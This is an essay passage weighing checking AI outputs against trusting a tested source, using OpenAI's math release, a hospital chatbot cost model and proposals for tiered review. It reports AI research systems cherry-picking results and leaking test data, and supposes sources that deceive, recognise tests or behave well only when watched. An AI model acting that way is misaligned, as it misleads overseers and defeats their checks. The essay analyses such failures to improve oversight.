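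If a paper comes with code, a reader can believe the coded theorem without trusting the model once someone has confirmed that the code compiles and that its theorem matches the one in the paper. By mid-November nobody had done all the recommended tests for many of the papers, though Xena saw no reason to expect failures. Until someone does, the reader is partly trusting OpenAI. That trust is somewhat justified because the code is public, and any mathematician with a suitable computer could expose a false claim about it. For the 38 or so theorems whose code leaves out the paper's main result, the reader can rely only on the results the code includes.

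Readers can easily overestimate what the code covers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, puts a "Lean" badge on each family of related papers that has some code. The family on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, includes at least four papers, and the badge alone doesn't show which of them the code covers.

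Readers of the roughly 400 papers without code can rely only on the model's record, their own reading and that of other mathematicians. OpenAI warned that some of these results "could have issues". Three withdrawals out of 400 is about 0.75%, but that counts only the errors found. The true rate would be 1.5% if readers had caught half of the faulty papers, and 7.5% if they had caught a tenth. The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake, so they are poor evidence of how often the model makes mistakes.

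Readers also can't assume that papers without code are as reliable as those with it. A wrong proof normally can't be turned into code that passes, so faulty papers will tend to stay in the group without code. In October, missing code was a weak reason for doubt, because OpenAI seems to have published before finishing some of the formalisations. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised to add more as the company obtained them. The longer a paper goes without a formalisation while similar papers get theirs, the more cautious a reader should be.

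The release also provoked a dispute over norms. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses the company of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". It objects that an independent advisory group had asked AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. OpenAI says it consulted that group and drew on its recommendations. The dispute matters little to someone who has checked a Lean proof, which is valid whoever published it, but it matters more to readers of the other papers, who depend on the publisher's care.

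A mathematician could reasonably build on one of these theorems if its code has passed the tests. A paper without code is good reason to think that a conjecture is probably settled, but it is a poor basis for several years of further work. The cost rule supports this distinction because a hidden mistake does more damage as people build more on the result.

### How the two approaches fail

| Type of failure | Checking each statement | Trusting a tested source |
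|---|---|---|
| Random error | Catches most errors, at a price | Lets every error through, but people can estimate how many |
| Systematic bias | Fails if the checker shares the bias | Fails if the test shares the bias or never covers the affected questions |
| Deception | Works if the checker can see evidence of the lie | Fails if the source can recognise tests |
| Scale | Costs rise with every statement | Testing costs rise little, but one fault can reach every user |
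| Loss of human skill | Keeps people in practice if they really do the checking | Can leave too few people able to test the next source |

Checking is most clearly better than trust when errors are random, because a track record can't show which particular answers are wrong. When there is systematic bias, trust can work better. Suppose a chatbot misreads a common abbreviation for a dose. Patients who check their answers will each have to find the mistake, and most won't. A tester who finds it once can get the developer to fix it for everybody. But if the tester's database contains the same misreading, the tester will miss the mistake whether they check 300 answers or 30,000.

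Deception is harder to catch because a deceptive source can choose which errors to make. The 80% detection rate might hold for honest mistakes but fall to 10% for lies written to get past a pharmacist. At an error rate of 2%, checking would then save only $1 per answer, so under the rule the hospital should not pay $5 for a check. The rule is right about these checks, but the hospital still has a chatbot that lies to patients. It needs either a different chatbot or a check that depends less on how convincing the answer looks.

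A proof checker is the best example of a check that persuasive writing cannot influence. For most medical answers, the nearest equivalent is looking up the original evidence.

### Checking some statements more than others

A hospital can check some of a chatbot's answers more closely than others. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes three levels of review for AI systems that do research. Automated checks would cover consistency, format and basic statistics. People would inspect a random sample of the work and anything flagged. High-stakes claims would get a full human review. An AI system that people had verified extensively in one field could receive lighter oversight there.

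The cost rule shows why this can work. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 20 errors, and an automatic filter flags 200 answers that include 15 of them. The error rate is 7.5% among the flagged answers and about 0.6% among the others, so only the flagged ones are worth checking. Checking them costs $1,000 and catches 12 errors. The eight remaining errors cost $4,000, so the total is $5,000, compared with $7,000 for checking everything.

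The savings depend on the quality of the flags. If the flags were no better than random, the same 200 checks would catch only about three errors, and the total cost would be $9,400. This could easily happen if the flags were based on the chatbot's own statements of low confidence, because a model that is confidently wrong or deceptive would not flag the answers that most need checking.

The random sample guards against this. Adding 100 random checks on unflagged answers raises the expected total from $5,000 to $5,250. The extra $250 buys some evidence of whether the filter works, though the hospital will need to combine several batches. The 100 checks would find at least one error about 40% of the time if the filter is good, and one or two errors on average if it is useless. Without the sample, the hospital would have no way to learn that its filter had stopped working.

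Lighter oversight for systems with good records is the riskiest part of Mo's proposal. It rewards a system for behaving well while people are watching, and a record from one model may not apply to the next. The stakes should therefore take priority over the record. A chatbot with 10,000 correct answers about common drugs should still get a full review before it advises on an experimental one. A new model version should also go without most of the old version's privileges until it has had its own trial.

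Full review can still fail if reviewers see only the finished work. Mo describes a study by Luo and colleagues of two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which write research papers largely by themselves. The systems chose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics and picked their best results after the fact. Reviewers needed the logs and code to detect these faults, which could easily go unnoticed in the papers alone. Yet Ding and colleagues found that most systems of this kind don't come with the records needed to reproduce a run. Keeping such records also has drawbacks, including storage costs and privacy risks when the research uses sensitive data.

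### Verification as the scarce resource

Catalini and colleagues argue that checking will become the main limit on what an economy can get from AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. This creates what they call a "runaway risk zone" of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Advice on drug combinations that nobody has studied would fall into this zone.

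Mo estimates that a similar gap, between scientific output and people's ability to verify it, could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 in five years. This assumes that the length of tasks AI agents can complete will keep doubling every four to seven months while human capacity to check stays constant. Either assumption could be wrong. Longer work is also not always harder to check in proportion to its length, since a computer can check millions of lines of proof while a person reads only the theorem.

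In mathematics, checking has been getting easier. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model formally verify their own papers. Buzzard writes in his introduction to the post that he probably wouldn't have believed this in 2024. A result that is hard to verify today may therefore be much easier to verify in two years.

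Easy checking can create its own problems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into code, but fear that a rushed effort would be more likely to do lasting damage than just waste resources. One obvious risk is that later proofs will build on definitions that nobody has read carefully.

The economic argument is more convincing outside mathematics. Faster computers don't shorten a five-year drug trial, which also needs clinicians and patients. If demand for pharmacists' time raised the price of a check from $5 to $20, the threshold in the hospital's rule would rise from 1.25% to 5%. By its own accounts, the hospital would then be right to let through far more errors. More accurate chatbots would reduce the need for checks, but people may also start using them for decisions where mistakes cost more.

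Catalini and colleagues expect firms to make money by insuring the results of AI work. An insurer that had to pay the full $500 for each wrong answer would have a reason to demand checks that the chatbot's operator would otherwise skip. It would also need a well-measured error rate to set a premium. But insurance works badly for the failures that matter most. If a thousand hospitals used the same chatbot and it developed a fault at all of them, their claims would arrive together.

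The number of people who can check what AI systems say may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which automating entry-level work removes the practice that turns beginners into experts. Experienced people may speed this up by recording their knowledge in data used to train their replacements.

Following the cost rule mechanically would make the problem worse. Suppose pharmacists get so little practice that they detect 40% of errors instead of 80%. At an error rate of 2%, a $5 check now prevents only $4 of losses, so the hospital stops checking and its pharmacists get even less practice. The calculation omits the value of the practice each check gives the pharmacist. Catalini and colleagues suggest using AI to give people simulated practice. A hospital could start by having junior pharmacists look for the errors it plants to measure detection, then showing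 them the ones they missed.
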